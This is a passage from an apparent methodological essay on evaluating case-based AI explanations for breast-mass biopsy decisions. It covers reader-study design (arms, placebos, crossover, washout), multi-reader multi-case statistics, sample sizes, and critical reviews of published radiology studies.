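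Even when people accept the matches, they may not be able to follow the reasoning. In an experiment that Nauta and Seifert describe, participants had to predict a model's output from its explanation. Depending on the type of explanation, they were correct 43% to 48% of the time when the model was right and 33% to 36% of the time when it was wrong. They did no better with prototype networks than with heatmaps. The participants were not radiologists judging mammograms, but the result is a reason to run the same test on a few radiologists before recruiting many.

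### Variety and correctness of the prototypes

IAIA-BL has so few prototypes that a radiologist can inspect all of them in one sitting. A second radiologist, who hasn't seen the labels, should name the margin type of each. Radiologists often differ about margins, so some disagreement is normal, but a prototype whose margin type is disputed makes a poor reference case.

Inspecting the weights can reveal other errors. Barnett and colleagues also trained a version of IAIA-BL that could take prototypes only from the finely annotated images. One of its prototypes for indistinct margins counted more towards a circumscribed margin than an indistinct one, so they removed that prototype. A radiologist who saw the patch labelled "indistinct" would have misread its effect on the score.

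The same version shows that a model can be accurate without having varied prototypes. Eight of its 15 prototypes were duplicates, and only six remained after the researchers removed these and the mislabelled one. Yet before this pruning, its AUC for margin type was 0.965, slightly higher than the 0.955 of the version with more varied prototypes. Duplicates do little harm to the AUC, but on the screen they can make one past case look like two independent pieces of evidence. Early users of the Duke interface also noticed such repetition.

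Developers should also check that each prototype stands for one thing. Nauta and Seifert suggest a test called intruder detection. A radiologist might see nine patches that closely match a prototype and one that doesn't, and try to pick out the odd one. Someone guessing will be right 10% of the time. If radiologists do little better than that, they can't tell what the prototype represents, and the clinicians who are supposed to use it can't either.

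Pathak and colleagues compared three prototype networks on mammograms, assessing the quality of the prototypes as well as accuracy. The networks came close to the black-box models in accuracy, but the researchers judged the prototypes not yet good enough in relevance, purity and variety. This is more direct evidence than the bird experiments, and it weakens the assumption that an accurate prototype network must have learned useful reference cases.

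Prototypes can also change when developers retrain a model, even on the same images, because training starts from random numbers. A hospital that approves one set of reference cases may receive a different set with the next software update. Barnett and colleagues point out that experts can remove prototypes that don't correspond to medically relevant features, which is an advantage over a black box. But removing or replacing a prototype changes the model's scores, so developers have to compare them with pathology results again.

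## Design a reader study that isolates the effect of the explanation

A radiologist who uses a case-based AI system sees a verdict and pictures of similar cases, and she probably spends longer on the mass than she would without them. If her decisions improve, the verdict, the pictures or the extra time could be the reason. To find out whether the similar cases helped, researchers have to compare the full system with displays that leave out one part at a time.

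### Five arms and the questions they answer

Each condition in which readers judge the masses is an arm of the study. Five arms are useful for a biopsy aid: unaided reading, unexplained advice, advice with similar cases, similar cases without advice, and a placebo that shows the AI's advice beside irrelevant cases. Different pairs of arms answer different questions:

| Arms compared | Question |
|---|---|
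| Advice with similar cases and unaided reading | Does the whole system improve on current practice? |
| Unexplained advice and unaided reading | Does the AI's estimate help by itself? |
| Advice with similar cases and unexplained advice | What do the similar cases add to the estimate? |
| Similar cases without advice and unaided reading | Do the cases help when there is no AI verdict? |
| Advice with similar cases and placebo | Does it matter which cases appear? |
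| Placebo and unexplained advice | Do extra pictures change decisions whatever they show? |

A study that compares only unaided reading with fully aided reading can't show that the explanation helped, because the AI's advice alone might have produced the same gain. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024), 69 physicians diagnosed chest X-rays in four arms. On the X-rays that the AI diagnosed correctly, the physicians were right 45% of the time unaided, 64% with the AI's diagnosis alone, 65% with a heatmap added, and 69% with four example images of the diagnosis added. With only the unaided and example-image arms, the study would have shown a gain of 24 percentage points, although the diagnosis alone accounted for 19 of them. The remaining 5 points are uncertain because each percentage has a standard error of about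 6 points.

Researchers have used the unexplained arm for some time. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) included both a no-AI and a no-explanation baseline in an experiment on judging the fat content of food. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, doesn't ask for this arm. Its guidance on reader studies, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), says that reading without the device is generally the most relevant comparison, which is reasonable because the FDA has to decide about the whole product. The guidance is non-binding and covers software that marks suspicious areas on an image. It excludes diagnostic aids such as a biopsy tool, though most of its advice on avoiding bias applies to them too.

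If researchers can run only two arms, they should compare unexplained advice with advice accompanied by similar cases. A third arm should be unaided reading. Suppose that unexplained advice lowers readers' AUC by 0.02 compared with unaided reading, and that adding similar cases restores half of the loss. The explanation helps, but readers' AUC is still 0.01 lower than it would be unaided, so the hospital would do better without the system.

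A study arm that shows readers similar cases without AI advice tests a separate question. A gain in that arm, like the small one that Muramatsu and colleagues found, doesn't show that similar cases would help when the system also gives a verdict. If the AI's estimate already conveys most of what the cases show, they may add nothing.

Five arms allow ten pairwise comparisons, and one of them may look impressive by chance. The investigators should therefore specify the main comparison in the study protocol before any reader starts.

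### Building a placebo explanation

People can perform better just because they believe they have help. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023), participants worked better and faster with a fake AI system, even when researchers told them it would perform poorly. The unexplained-advice arm controls for this belief, but not for the more impressive look of a screen full of diagnosed cases or the extra time readers spend looking at it.

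*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested written explanations of energy forecasts and included a placebo control. The explanations increased the judges' confidence without improving their accuracy on any of five tasks, and the control indicated that the presence of text caused the increase, regardless of its content. The result is a reason to include a placebo arm, but it isn't evidence about radiologists because the judges were language models.

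For a retrieval system, the simplest placebo is the set of cases that the system found for a different mass. If the real display always has four benign and four malignant cases, the placebo should too, with the same layout and labels, so that only the resemblance to the new mass is missing. With a prototype network, the reader will notice a contradiction if the model labels a margin spiculated and the placebo shows a circumscribed patch. A better placebo would show a patch that has the same margin label but matches the new mass poorly.

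Some readers may still notice that the cases don't resemble the mass and then distrust the advice as well. This would make the placebo arm perform worse than the arm with unexplained advice and exaggerate the benefit of real similar cases. Researchers should keep the arm with unexplained advice even when they have a placebo, and ask readers afterwards whether they noticed anything odd. They can state in the consent form that the relevance of the displayed cases varies.

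If readers make better decisions with similar cases than with unexplained advice, but no better than with the placebo, they probably gained from taking a longer look. A hospital could get that benefit without a retrieval system.

### Crossover or parallel groups

In a crossover study, every reader judges every mass in each arm, in separate sessions. In a parallel-group study, each reader works in one arm. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) used parallel groups, randomly assigning 113 radiologists to see either an AI score for each chest X-ray or the same score with a heatmap. Experience in one arm therefore could not affect performance in the other.

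Crossover studies need far fewer readers, because each radiologist is compared with herself and differences in skill cancel out. However, the order of the arms can affect the result. *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024) describes an experiment with breast tissue images in which every clinician worked first unaided, then with AI suggestions, and then with more and more explanation. Because the order was fixed, any improvement towards the end could be due to practice, and any decline could be due to fatigue.

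The usual remedy is to balance the order. Readers judge half of the masses in one arm and half in the other during the first session, and swap them in the second. *Artificial intelligence assisted detection of large vessel occlusion on CT angiography* used this plan for 20 brain scans. With three arms and three equal groups of masses, a Latin square does the same job:

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
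|---|---|---|---|
| Masses A | Unaided | Unexplained advice | Advice with similar cases |
| Masses B | Unexplained advice | Advice with similar cases | Unaided |
| Masses C | Advice with similar cases | Unaided | Unexplained advice |

By the end, every reader has judged every mass in every arm, and each arm has appeared in every session. In this square, unexplained advice never comes directly after advice with similar cases, so half the readers should complete the sessions in reverse order.

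Readers also need a break between sessions, called a washout, to forget the images. The FDA recommends at least four weeks, and *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* reports that researchers often wait at least a month. The brain-scan study used a break of at least two weeks. In *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation*, nine dermatologists diagnosed 100 skin images unaided and saw the same images a day later, each with six similar cases. The researchers rotated the images by 180° to make them harder to recognise, but a one-day washout is short, and the aided reading always came second.

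After a washout period, readers may have forgotten particular images but still retain some of what they learned. A resident who has studied hundreds of similar cases with known diagnoses may read better in all later sessions, including those without similar cases. The measured benefit would then be too small. Researchers can check for this by analysing the first session separately, since readers have not yet learned from an earlier one.

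Trust can also carry over between conditions. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 clinical participants judged 20 chest X-rays in each of four conditions, one of which was advice without an explanation. The researchers repeatedly told them that each condition used a different AI model, so that a bad experience with one kind of explanation wouldn't affect their view of the next.

A full crossover with five arms would take five sessions and at least 16 weeks. Solomon and colleagues avoided this by showing each physician 12 X-rays, each only once, with three in each arm, and randomising which X-ray appeared in which arm. This design needs no washout, but each physician sees different patients in each arm, which adds noise. It suits secondary arms, such as the placebo, better than the main comparison.

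### The problem with sequential reading

In sequential reading, the reader judges a mass unaided, then immediately sees the aid and can revise her judgement. Muramatsu and colleagues used this method. It is quick, and there is little random variation between the two judgements because they are only seconds or minutes apart.

The FDA describes two biases. Readers get more time with each case when they use the aid, so some of the improvement may come from the second look. They also know that help is coming and may put less effort into the first judgement, which makes the aid seem more useful. To discourage this, the FDA suggests randomly choosing some cases to be read without the aid, and telling the reader that a case is one of these only after she has given her first judgement.

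Adding unexplained advice as a middle step doesn't solve the problem. If a reader judges a mass unaided, then with the AI's estimate, then with similar cases as well, any improvement at the last step could come from the third look rather than the similar cases. Researchers who want to keep sequential reading could replace the similar cases in randomly chosen readings with placebo cases or a plain request to look again.

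The method should also match how clinicians will use the tool. If radiologists will see the AI's estimate from the start, a study that makes them commit to a judgement first may underestimate how strongly the advice influences them.

A study can also make looking at the similar cases optional or mandatory. *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT* compares sessions without a retrieval tool, with optional use and with mandatory use. Readers had high confidence in 50% of diagnoses in each of the two optional sessions, but in only 32% both without the tool and when they had to use it. The researchers suggest that mandatory use may have lowered confidence when the results conflicted with the reader's own diagnosis.

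If opening the explanations will be optional in the clinic, it should be optional in the study. The analysis should then include every mass in the explanation arm, whether or not the reader opened the similar cases. Comparing only the masses where readers opened them with those where they didn't would be misleading. Radiologists are likely to open the explanations for difficult masses, so opening them would be associated with more mistakes even if the explanations didn't cause any.

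### Choosing readers, masses and images

A biopsy study should include both community radiologists and breast specialists as readers. The FDA warns that a few readers from the same clinic may not represent the wider group of readers, and advises that the clinicians who establish the correct diagnoses shouldn't also be readers. If residents also take part, researchers should randomise them separately and report their results separately, because an aid that helps trainees may not help specialists.

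Adding cancers to a reader study saves time but can change how readers judge the masses, an effect the FDA calls context bias. Suppose that 30% of the masses in a clinic's biopsy list are malignant, but 50% of those in the study are. The odds of cancer before anyone looks at an image rise from 30:70 to 50:50, a factor of 2.33. A mass with a 2% risk in the clinic would have a 4.5% risk in the study. If readers notice the higher cancer rate and send nearly everything for biopsy, the study can't show that an aid leads to more biopsies.

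Some of this bias cancels out because both arms contain the same masses. Researchers can also mostly avoid it. Around a third of biopsied lesions are malignant, so a biopsy study needs few or no extra cancers, unlike a screening study, which needs many. It does need plenty of masses with an estimated risk near the 2% threshold. Researchers can select these by the BI-RADS category in the original report, then weight the results to match the clinic's mix of masses.

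Readers should see the full mammogram in every arm, along with any earlier images and ultrasound that they would have at work. Muramatsu and colleagues showed crops, and their Japanese readers often complained that they couldn't compare the density of the mass with the rest of the breast. Showing only crops will also make the advice of a model such as IAIA-BL seem more valuable than it would in the clinic, because the model already works from a crop and only the radiologist loses information.

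For each mass, the reader should decide for or against a biopsy before giving a probability of cancer. The FDA gives this order as an example and recommends basing sensitivity and specificity on the explicit decision. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* describes a study that recorded both a malignancy score and a decision on whether to recall the patient. The AUC improved modestly, but accuracy didn't change significantly. If the researchers had recorded only the score, the study would have looked like a clear success. Masses used for practice with the probability scale shouldn't appear in the test.

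### Including wrong advice

A useful explanation should help radiologists recognise bad advice, but a study may contain too few examples of bad advice to test this. If a model wrongly places 3% of cancers below the biopsy threshold, a study with 100 cancers will have about three such errors.

Solomon and colleagues chose their X-rays so that the AI was wrong in a third of cases. *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* randomly gave physicians suggestions from either a model that was 47% accurate or a version artificially improved to 84%. This shows how the quality of advice affects decisions. The method is harder to use with case-based explanations, because an altered verdict would no longer match the similar cases beside it. Researchers should therefore use the model's real errors, with the explanations it produced for them.

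The average benefit of an explanation depends on how often the AI is wrong. In the study by Solomon and colleagues, example images raised accuracy by 5 points over the diagnosis alone when the AI was right and made no difference when it was wrong. With a third of the advice wrong, the average gain is about 3.3 points. With a tenth wrong, it would be 4.5 points if physicians responded in the same way, but they might not, because people who see errors more often may become more sceptical.

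The FDA advises against selecting extra cases based on how the software performed on them. It is probably best to use two sets of masses. The main set, selected without looking at the AI's output, measures the overall effect on biopsy decisions. A smaller set with many AI errors, analysed separately, shows what readers do when the advice is wrong.

### Why readers and cases are both samples

Hospitals want to know whether the tool will help radiologists outside the study with other patients. The study's readers and masses are samples of those larger groups, and different samples would give a somewhat different result. Multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) analysis accounts for the uncertainty from sampling both readers and masses.

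Suppose an aid raises the AUC of two of ten readers by 0.05 and doesn't affect the other eight, for an average gain of 0.01. With enough masses, this gain could be highly significant in an analysis that treats these ten readers as the only ones of interest. But another ten radiologists might not include anyone who benefits. If the analysis treats the readers as a sample of radiologists, the 95% confidence interval for the average gain runs from about −0.005 to 0.025, so the aid may have no average benefit.

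Ignoring the variation between cases causes a similar problem. Senoner and colleagues measured radiologists' accuracy giving equal weight to X-rays with and without lung lesions. Average accuracy was 79.1% with the AI score alone and 83.8% with a heatmap added. Only 7 of the 50 X-rays showed lesions, and both groups detected 90.4% of them, so the improvement came entirely from the other 43. Radiologists with heatmaps judged about four more of those correctly, on average. The main statistical tests compared radiologists and treated the X-rays as fixed. They are good evidence that heatmaps would help other radiologists on these 50 images, but if a few unusually clear heatmaps produced most of the gain, it might be smaller on new images.

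The Obuchowski–Rockette method starts with one AUC for each reader in each arm. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* gives the model as:

AUCᵢⱼ = μ + τᵢ + Rⱼ + (τR)ᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here μ is the overall average, τᵢ is the effect of arm i, and Rⱼ is the general skill of reader j. The term (τR)ᵢⱼ is how much more or less than average reader j benefits from arm i, and εᵢⱼ is the error from using a limited set of cases. All readers judge the same masses, so their errors are correlated. If two readers' errors are more strongly correlated within an arm than between arms, some masses make one arm look better for all readers, and the method widens the confidence interval to account for this.

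The Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz method serves the same purpose by leaving out one mass at a time. If a reader's AUC is 0.900 with 100 masses and 0.899 without a particular mass, that mass gets a value of 100 × 0.900 − 99 × 0.899 = 0.999. The method calculates this value for every combination of reader, arm and mass, then uses analysis of variance to separate the effect of the arm from variation between readers and between masses.

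Accounting for case variation can change a conclusion. For the American readers in the study by Muramatsu and colleagues, a simple paired test of the ten AUC changes gives a p-value of about 0.035. The published MRMC analysis, which accounts for case variation, gives 0.047, barely under the usual threshold of 0.05.

### How many readers and masses

For a crossover study, a rough formula gives the number of readers:

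n ≈ 7.84 × SD² / δ²

δ is the smallest average gain worth detecting, and SD is the standard deviation of the readers' individual gains. The factor 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which gives an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the 5% level if the true gain is δ.

In the study by Muramatsu and colleagues, the readers' AUC changes had an SD of 0.011 in the American group and 0.023 in the Japanese group. To detect a gain of 0.01, researchers would need 7.84 × 0.011² / 0.01² = 9.5, or about 10 readers, with the American SD, and about 40 with the Japanese one. The formula slightly underestimates the number needed when groups are small, so 12 would be safer than 10. Both SDs come from studies of similar images without AI advice, so a pilot study should measure the SD for the planned comparison.

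According to *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis*, a typical study has 4 to 10 readers, 25 to 100 cases with the disease, and 25 to 100 without it. With ten readers and an SD of 0.023, the smallest gain a study could reliably detect is about 0.02, twice the average improvement in the American group.

A parallel-group design needs many more readers. The unaided AUCs of the American readers had an SD of 0.04, almost four times the SD of their changes in AUC. Comparing two separate groups also doubles the factor in the sample-size formula, so detecting a gain of 0.01 would take about 250 radiologists in each group.

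None of these numbers account for the limited sample of masses. Suppose that, with 100 masses, chance differences between sets of masses give the average gain a standard error of 0.005. A true gain of 0.01 would then be significant only about half the time, even with unlimited readers. With ten readers and an SD of 0.011, the total standard error is √(0.011²/10 + 0.005²) = 0.0061, and the probability of a significant result falls to about 37%. Twenty readers and 400 masses would raise it to about 80%. Reading 400 masses in two arms is a lot of work for each radiologist, so researchers may have to divide the masses among groups of readers.

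The same formula works for net benefit if the SD of the readers' changes in net benefit replaces the AUC figure. Researchers will probably need more masses, because only decisions that change near the threshold affect the result.

### A weak design: heatmaps for lung cancer

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (Nady, Salem and colleagues, 2026) reports that heatmaps raised radiologists' accuracy from 96.7% to 99.9% and cut reading time by about 25%. Three radiologists judged 912 CT images, first without heatmaps and then with them. The researchers conclude that explainable AI improves accuracy, but their design can't support this.

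The study had no arm in which radiologists saw the model's verdict without an explanation. A radiologist who sees a heatmap highlighting a suspected tumour can also infer that the model has probably found one. Nady and colleagues report test accuracies of 99.5% and 99.9% for their two best models, so radiologists could have reached almost the same accuracy by copying the verdict, without learning anything from the explanation.

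The heatmaps also always came second, and the paper doesn't mention a washout period. Radiologists may have remembered some of the images or corrected mistakes on a second look. Having already seen the images could explain the shorter reading time too.

The study was smaller than it looks, because its 912 test images came from only 24 patients, with 38 images each. An improvement from 96.7% to 99.9% means about 29 more correct images per radiologist, which is fewer than the 38 from one patient. A radiologist could therefore make the whole gain by changing her mind about one patient. The labels may also be a problem. The labelled dataset has 80 cancer patients with 38 images each, and exactly 3,040 images labelled as cancer, which suggests that every image from a cancer patient got that label, whether or not a tumour was visible in it.

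Three readers are also too few to show how much the benefit varies between readers. The paper gives only the average accuracy, with no confidence interval for the improvement. If the three radiologists had gained 1, 3 and 5.6 percentage points, the average would match the reported 3.2 points, but the 95% confidence interval would run from −2.5 to 8.9 points, even before allowing for the small number of patients.

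A better version would use complete scans from several hundred patients and count each patient once. At least ten radiologists would read each scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the AI's verdict alone and once with the verdict plus a heatmap, in balanced order. The scans should be harder, because radiologists who are already right 96.7% of the time have little room to improve.

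## What reader studies of case-based explanations have found

Chisako Muramatsu and her co-workers ran the most detailed experiments with similar mammograms, showing readers diagnosed cases without any AI verdict. Duke's team has tested its prototype network, which does give a verdict, with three readers. Studies of spine and chest X-rays provide some of the missing evidence.

### Early tests with similar mammograms

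Earlier researchers had shown radiologists similar images together with a predicted diagnosis. In 2000, for example, Sklansky and colleagues displayed a map of archived microcalcifications that marked the new case's position and the region where biopsy was advisable. Some of these systems seemed useful, but Muramatsu and colleagues point out that nobody could tell whether the images or the predictions had helped, so they tested the images alone.

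The first results were disappointing. *Investigation of similarity measures for selection of similar images in computer-aided diagnosis* (Muramatsu, 2008) describes a test in which eleven radiologists assessed 60 masses, half of them malignant. Their AUC was about the same with and without similar images. Muramatsu suggests that the test had too few cases, too many small or extremely difficult masses, and too strict a rule for matching masses by size.

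In 2010 the group published a study with 100 masses and eleven readers: three attending breast radiologists, three breast imaging fellows and five residents. The average AUC again hardly changed. The researchers had used a computer's estimate of each mass's likelihood of cancer to screen confusing cases out of the archive, but the estimate was not accurate enough to exclude them all. They found that textbook cases made radiologists comfortable, while atypical ones, especially cancers, could make them anxious.

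For the next study, Muramatsu herself graded every mass from 1 (difficult to classify) to 4 (easy). The archive included only masses graded 3 or 4, and the test masses were graded 2 to 4, so the experiment excluded the hardest masses, those graded 1.

### Why the larger gain is less certain

With the cleaner archive, the American readers' average AUC rose from 0.915 to 0.924 (p = 0.047). In Japan, where ten of the eleven readers were certified in breast imaging, it rose from 0.913 to 0.925 (p = 0.13). The Japanese gain is larger but not statistically significant. The reason becomes clear from the change in each reader's AUC, calculated here from the published figures:

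| Reader | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | +0.011 | +0.006 | −0.002 | −0.005 | +0.001 | +0.025 | +0.003 | +0.026 | +0.003 | +0.022 | – |
| Japan | +0.003 | +0.031 | +0.011 | −0.028 | 0 | +0.031 | +0.009 | +0.053 | +0.022 | −0.016 | +0.016 |

(The letters stand for different people in the two countries.)

The ten American changes average 0.009, with a standard deviation of 0.011. Dividing the standard deviation by √10 gives a standard error of 0.0036, so the 95% confidence interval for the average gain runs from about 0.001 to 0.017. The eleven Japanese changes average 0.012, but their standard deviation is twice as large, at 0.023. Their standard error is 0.0068, and the interval runs from −0.003 to 0.027.

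So the Japanese result is compatible with no benefit and with a benefit three times the American average. One reader, H, accounts for 40% of the total Japanese gain. Without H, the average gain would be 0.008. If the Japanese readers had varied only as much as the Americans did, their average gain of 0.012 would have been significant (p < 0.01).

These intervals reflect only the variation between readers, unlike the published p-values, which come from a multi-reader multi-case analysis. The two intervals overlap almost completely, and the averages differ by only 0.003, less than half the standard error of that difference, so the results do not show that similar images work in the United States but not in Japan.

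Both groups read sequentially, with no control for the effect of a second look, so the second look alone could explain some or all of a gain of about 0.01.

### Residents gained more than specialists

Muramatsu, Schmidt and colleagues (2009), in *Presentation of similar images for diagnosis of breast masses on mammograms*, report that five residents' average AUC rose from 0.880 to 0.896 (p = 0.040). This is almost certainly the same result that appears in the later paper, so it should be counted only once. American readers F to J in the later paper have exactly these averages, and both papers describe the same mix of five residents and five breast radiologists.

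The match implies that readers A to E are the breast radiologists, whose average AUC went from 0.950 to 0.953. Nearly all of the American gain therefore came from the residents, who improved by 0.016 on average, compared with 0.002 for the specialists. Even so, the similar images closed less than a quarter of the gap between residents and specialists. The specialists had little room to improve on a test without difficult masses, so their result doesn't show that similar images are useless to experts.

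The 2009 paper's most relevant finding for biopsy decisions is that the residents first gave four cancers fairly low ratings, then raised them close to the specialists' level after seeing the similar images. If any of the first ratings would have meant no biopsy, the images would have prevented a missed cancer. However, the researchers picked out these four cancers afterwards, and they warn that the images may have made some readers more suspicious of benign masses.

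### How many ratings moved the right way

Readers' ratings moved a good deal in both directions, which the average AUC doesn't show. Muramatsu and colleagues counted a mass as helped if a reader's rating moved by more than 0.1 towards the correct diagnosis, and as harmed if it moved that far the other way. Out of 100 masses, an average of 13 were helped and 8 harmed for American readers, compared with 16 helped and 7 harmed for Japanese readers. The similar images made little or no difference for more than three-quarters of the masses.

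These counts favour the similar images in both countries (p = 0.04 and p = 0.01). In Japan, they do so more clearly than the AUC. One reason is that a rating can move in the right direction without changing the order of the cases, which leaves the AUC unchanged. The test on the counts also accounts only for variation among readers and treats the 100 masses as fixed.

The 0.1 rule fits the biopsy decision badly. If the ratings were probabilities, lowering a benign mass's rating from 0.03 to 0.01 would spare a woman a biopsy, but the change is too small to count. Raising the rating from 0.5 to 0.7 would count as harm, although she would have a biopsy either way.

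The direction of the harm differed between the countries. Among the Americans, most of the masses whose ratings got worse were benign. Some American readers became worried after seeing the reference images, even about masses they had first judged benign. Japanese readers tended to rate benign masses low initially and then became more confident in those ratings. In one published example, readers first judged a benign mass to be somewhere between uncertain and probably benign. Several Americans then raised their ratings, while most of the Japanese readers left theirs unchanged.

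Muramatsu and colleagues suggest several explanations. American radiologists concentrate on the margin, while the Japanese readers also consider how dense the mass is, partly because dense breasts are common in Japan and hide margins. American radiologists may also fear lawsuits more, since about half of them had faced a malpractice claim in a survey the paper cites. But half of the American readers were residents, while the certified Japanese readers had an average of 13 years' experience, so training could explain the difference as well as nationality.

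If a tool makes readers more suspicious of every mass, for whatever reason, they will find a few more cancers but also biopsy more benign masses. This shift won't change the AUC if the ratings keep their order.

### When a resemblance adds no new evidence

When a mass looks unlike its diagnosis, similar images tend to reinforce a reader's first error because the reader can count the same evidence twice.

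Suppose a cancer has an unusually smooth edge. The radiologist notices the edge and puts the risk at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. The screen then shows four benign masses that closely resemble the new one and four cancers that don't. If she treats this as new evidence and divides the odds by six, they fall to 1 to 54, or a risk of 1.8%, just below the biopsy threshold. But the benign masses resemble the new one because of its smooth edge, which she has already taken into account, so her estimate should have stayed near 10%.

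The opposite error does less damage. If a benign mass looks malignant and the similar cases raise the radiologist's estimate of malignancy from 60% to 90%, the patient has a biopsy she would have had anyway. The danger to patients therefore comes mostly from cancers that look benign.

Muramatsu and colleagues believe that atypical masses are relatively rare, but about a tenth of the circumscribed masses in the earlier tomosynthesis series were cancers. That series had a higher proportion of cancers than a screening clinic would see, but the same is true of many biopsy lists.

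A rough calculation shows how much excluding difficult masses could matter. Suppose that one mass in ten at a clinic is atypical, and that similar images mislead the reader on half of those and help with none. If the American counts apply to the other 90 masses in every 100, the images help with about 11.7 and harm about 7.2. Adding the five atypical masses brings the number harmed to 12.2, slightly more than the number helped. Both assumptions are invented, but they aren't extreme. Muramatsu and colleagues say that the benefit could be much smaller among real patients. They also say that their readers' high initial AUCs left less room to improve, which may have made the measured benefit smaller.

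Excluding atypical cases from the archive also has a drawback, because seeing a few smooth-edged cancers could remind a radiologist that such cancers exist. The 2010 study suggests that these cases unsettle readers, but a little unease may be appropriate for a mass near the 2% threshold. A future study could compare archives with and without atypical cases, using test masses that include difficult ones.

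### When the nearest cases act as a verdict

The displays in these studies always contained equal numbers of benign and malignant cases. In *Retrieval of Reference Cases*, Muramatsu, Endo and colleagues (2013) instead showed the five most similar images for each mammographic view, along with a map of the archive. Eleven physicians and eleven radiological technologists trained to read mammograms rated 98 masses, each visible on two views, before and after seeing the display.

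In both groups, the similar images improved readers' ratings for more masses than they worsened. They were likely to help when most of the images retrieved for each view had the same diagnosis as the new mass. When the images for the two views suggested different diagnoses, the readers, especially the technologists, tended to follow the more suspicious view and raise their ratings.

This suggests that readers were using the majority diagnosis as advice. Predicting a diagnosis from the majority among the nearest known cases is a standard classification method, so showing four cancers out of five cases amounts to a prediction of "malignant", even though no verdict appears. Researchers who use such a display should record the majority diagnosis for each mass and analyse right and wrong majorities separately, as they would for an explicit AI prediction.

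Following the more suspicious view is sensible when a missed cancer counts as much as 49 unnecessary biopsies, but it will still produce extra biopsies. The published summary gives no AUCs or biopsy decisions, so we can't weigh those extra biopsies against any cancers found.

### Duke's trial run with IAIA-BL

Unlike Muramatsu's displays, Duke's interface gives readers an AI verdict along with the comparison cases. Mitra and colleagues tried several layouts for it. Full heatmaps showed more than radiologists could take in quickly, and boxes around the matching region enclosed too much of the lesion. The team settled on a transparent overlay that marks the top 5% of pixels, and replaced the raw similarity scores with "high", "medium" and "low".

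Three people then tried the interface on 75 patients: a radiologist with nine years of general clinical experience, a professor of medical physics and a graduate student in computer science. All three became more confident when the AI was right. Their estimates of malignancy changed in different ways:

| Reader | Effect of AI assistance on malignancy estimates |
|---|---|
| Radiologist | No change overall; she rarely moved an estimate |
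| Medical physicist | Worse when the AI was wrong |
| Graduate student | Better whether the AI was right or wrong |

Of the three, only the radiologist resembles the intended user, and the system did not improve her estimates. The physicist's result is an early sign of overreliance. The student's result is harder to interpret because she improved even where the AI was wrong. Something other than the AI's verdict must have helped her, perhaps the comparison cases or the extra attention.

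Mitra and colleagues rightly say that the trial was too small for general conclusions. But their abstract reports that the model increased readers' confidence and accuracy, and doesn't mention that the radiologist's malignancy estimates didn't improve. All three readers had also helped develop IAIA-BL. They knew how the model worked and what its weaknesses were, so their reactions may not predict those of a radiologist using it for the first time.

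The trial was more useful for finding faults in the explanations. Some circumscribed prototypes matched the whole lesion instead of its margin. The interface also sometimes gave a low similarity rating to comparison cases that looked very much like the new mass, which confused readers. A radiologist then has to decide whether to trust the rating or her own eyes, and neither choice helps her judge the model's prediction.

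Mitra and colleagues announced a larger study in four blocks, two with the AI panel and two without. Their project poster lists a study with more radiologists and trainees among its future plans. The four-block design would measure the effect of the whole system, but not the effect of the comparison cases alone, because the panel shows the predicted margin and the model's confidence before the reader opens any explanation. Disabling the explanation buttons in one of the two AI blocks would provide the missing comparison without taking more of the readers' time.

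### Spine X-rays and the rise to 80.9%

Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024), in *Never tell me the odds*, argue for withholding the AI's verdict. They worry that ready-made answers make doctors dependent on the machine and erode their skills, though they acknowledge that this danger still needs strong empirical confirmation. They propose "frictional AI", systems designed to make the user think. Their system shows similar cases with each possible diagnosis and leaves the conclusion to the doctor.

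Sixteen orthopaedists, ten specialists and six residents, looked for fractures on 18 X-rays of the spine. After giving a first diagnosis, each saw three similar cases and could change the answer. Accuracy over the 288 diagnoses rose from 78.8% to 80.9%:

| First diagnosis | Final diagnosis | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 222 |
| Wrong | Right | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | 5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 50 |

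Cabitza and colleagues report that the rise from 78.8% to 80.9% was not statistically significant (p = 0.53). A review by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, nevertheless treats it as a success for case-based explanations, listing it among "significant accuracy improvements".

Their test was not ideal, because it treats the first and final diagnoses as if they came from different doctors. A paired test uses only the 16 diagnoses that changed. If the similar cases had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as the observed 11 to 5 would occur about 21% of the time. This is stronger evidence of an effect than their p-value of 0.53, but it is still weak, and the paired test ignores that all the diagnoses concern the same 18 images.

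The word "significant" may have come from another statistic. Cabitza and colleagues also compare the odds of a correct diagnosis with and without support, a measure they call technology impact, and describe it as significantly positive. The counts in the table don't support that description. They give an odds ratio of 1.14. By the standard formula, the 95% interval is 0.76 to 1.71, which includes 1, the value for no effect.

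The result for specialists is more encouraging. They corrected ten wrong diagnoses and changed two correct ones to wrong, while residents corrected one and changed three to wrong (calculated from the percentages in the paper). Six of the ten specialists became more accurate, and none of the residents did. In the American mammogram study, by contrast, residents gained most. The residents in the spine study started out more accurate than the specialists (83% against 76%), possibly because they took more care over the task, and the similar cases almost closed the gap. Both studies had too few images and too few changed diagnoses to show who benefits.

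The design of the display may have kept the number of changes low. After the doctor answered, the system chose two cases with the diagnosis the doctor had given and one with the opposite diagnosis. A doctor who was wrong therefore saw two cases that supported the mistake and one that contradicted it. Doctors corrected only 11 of their 61 initial errors. A balanced display like the one in the mammogram studies would have been a fairer test of whether similar cases help people change their minds.

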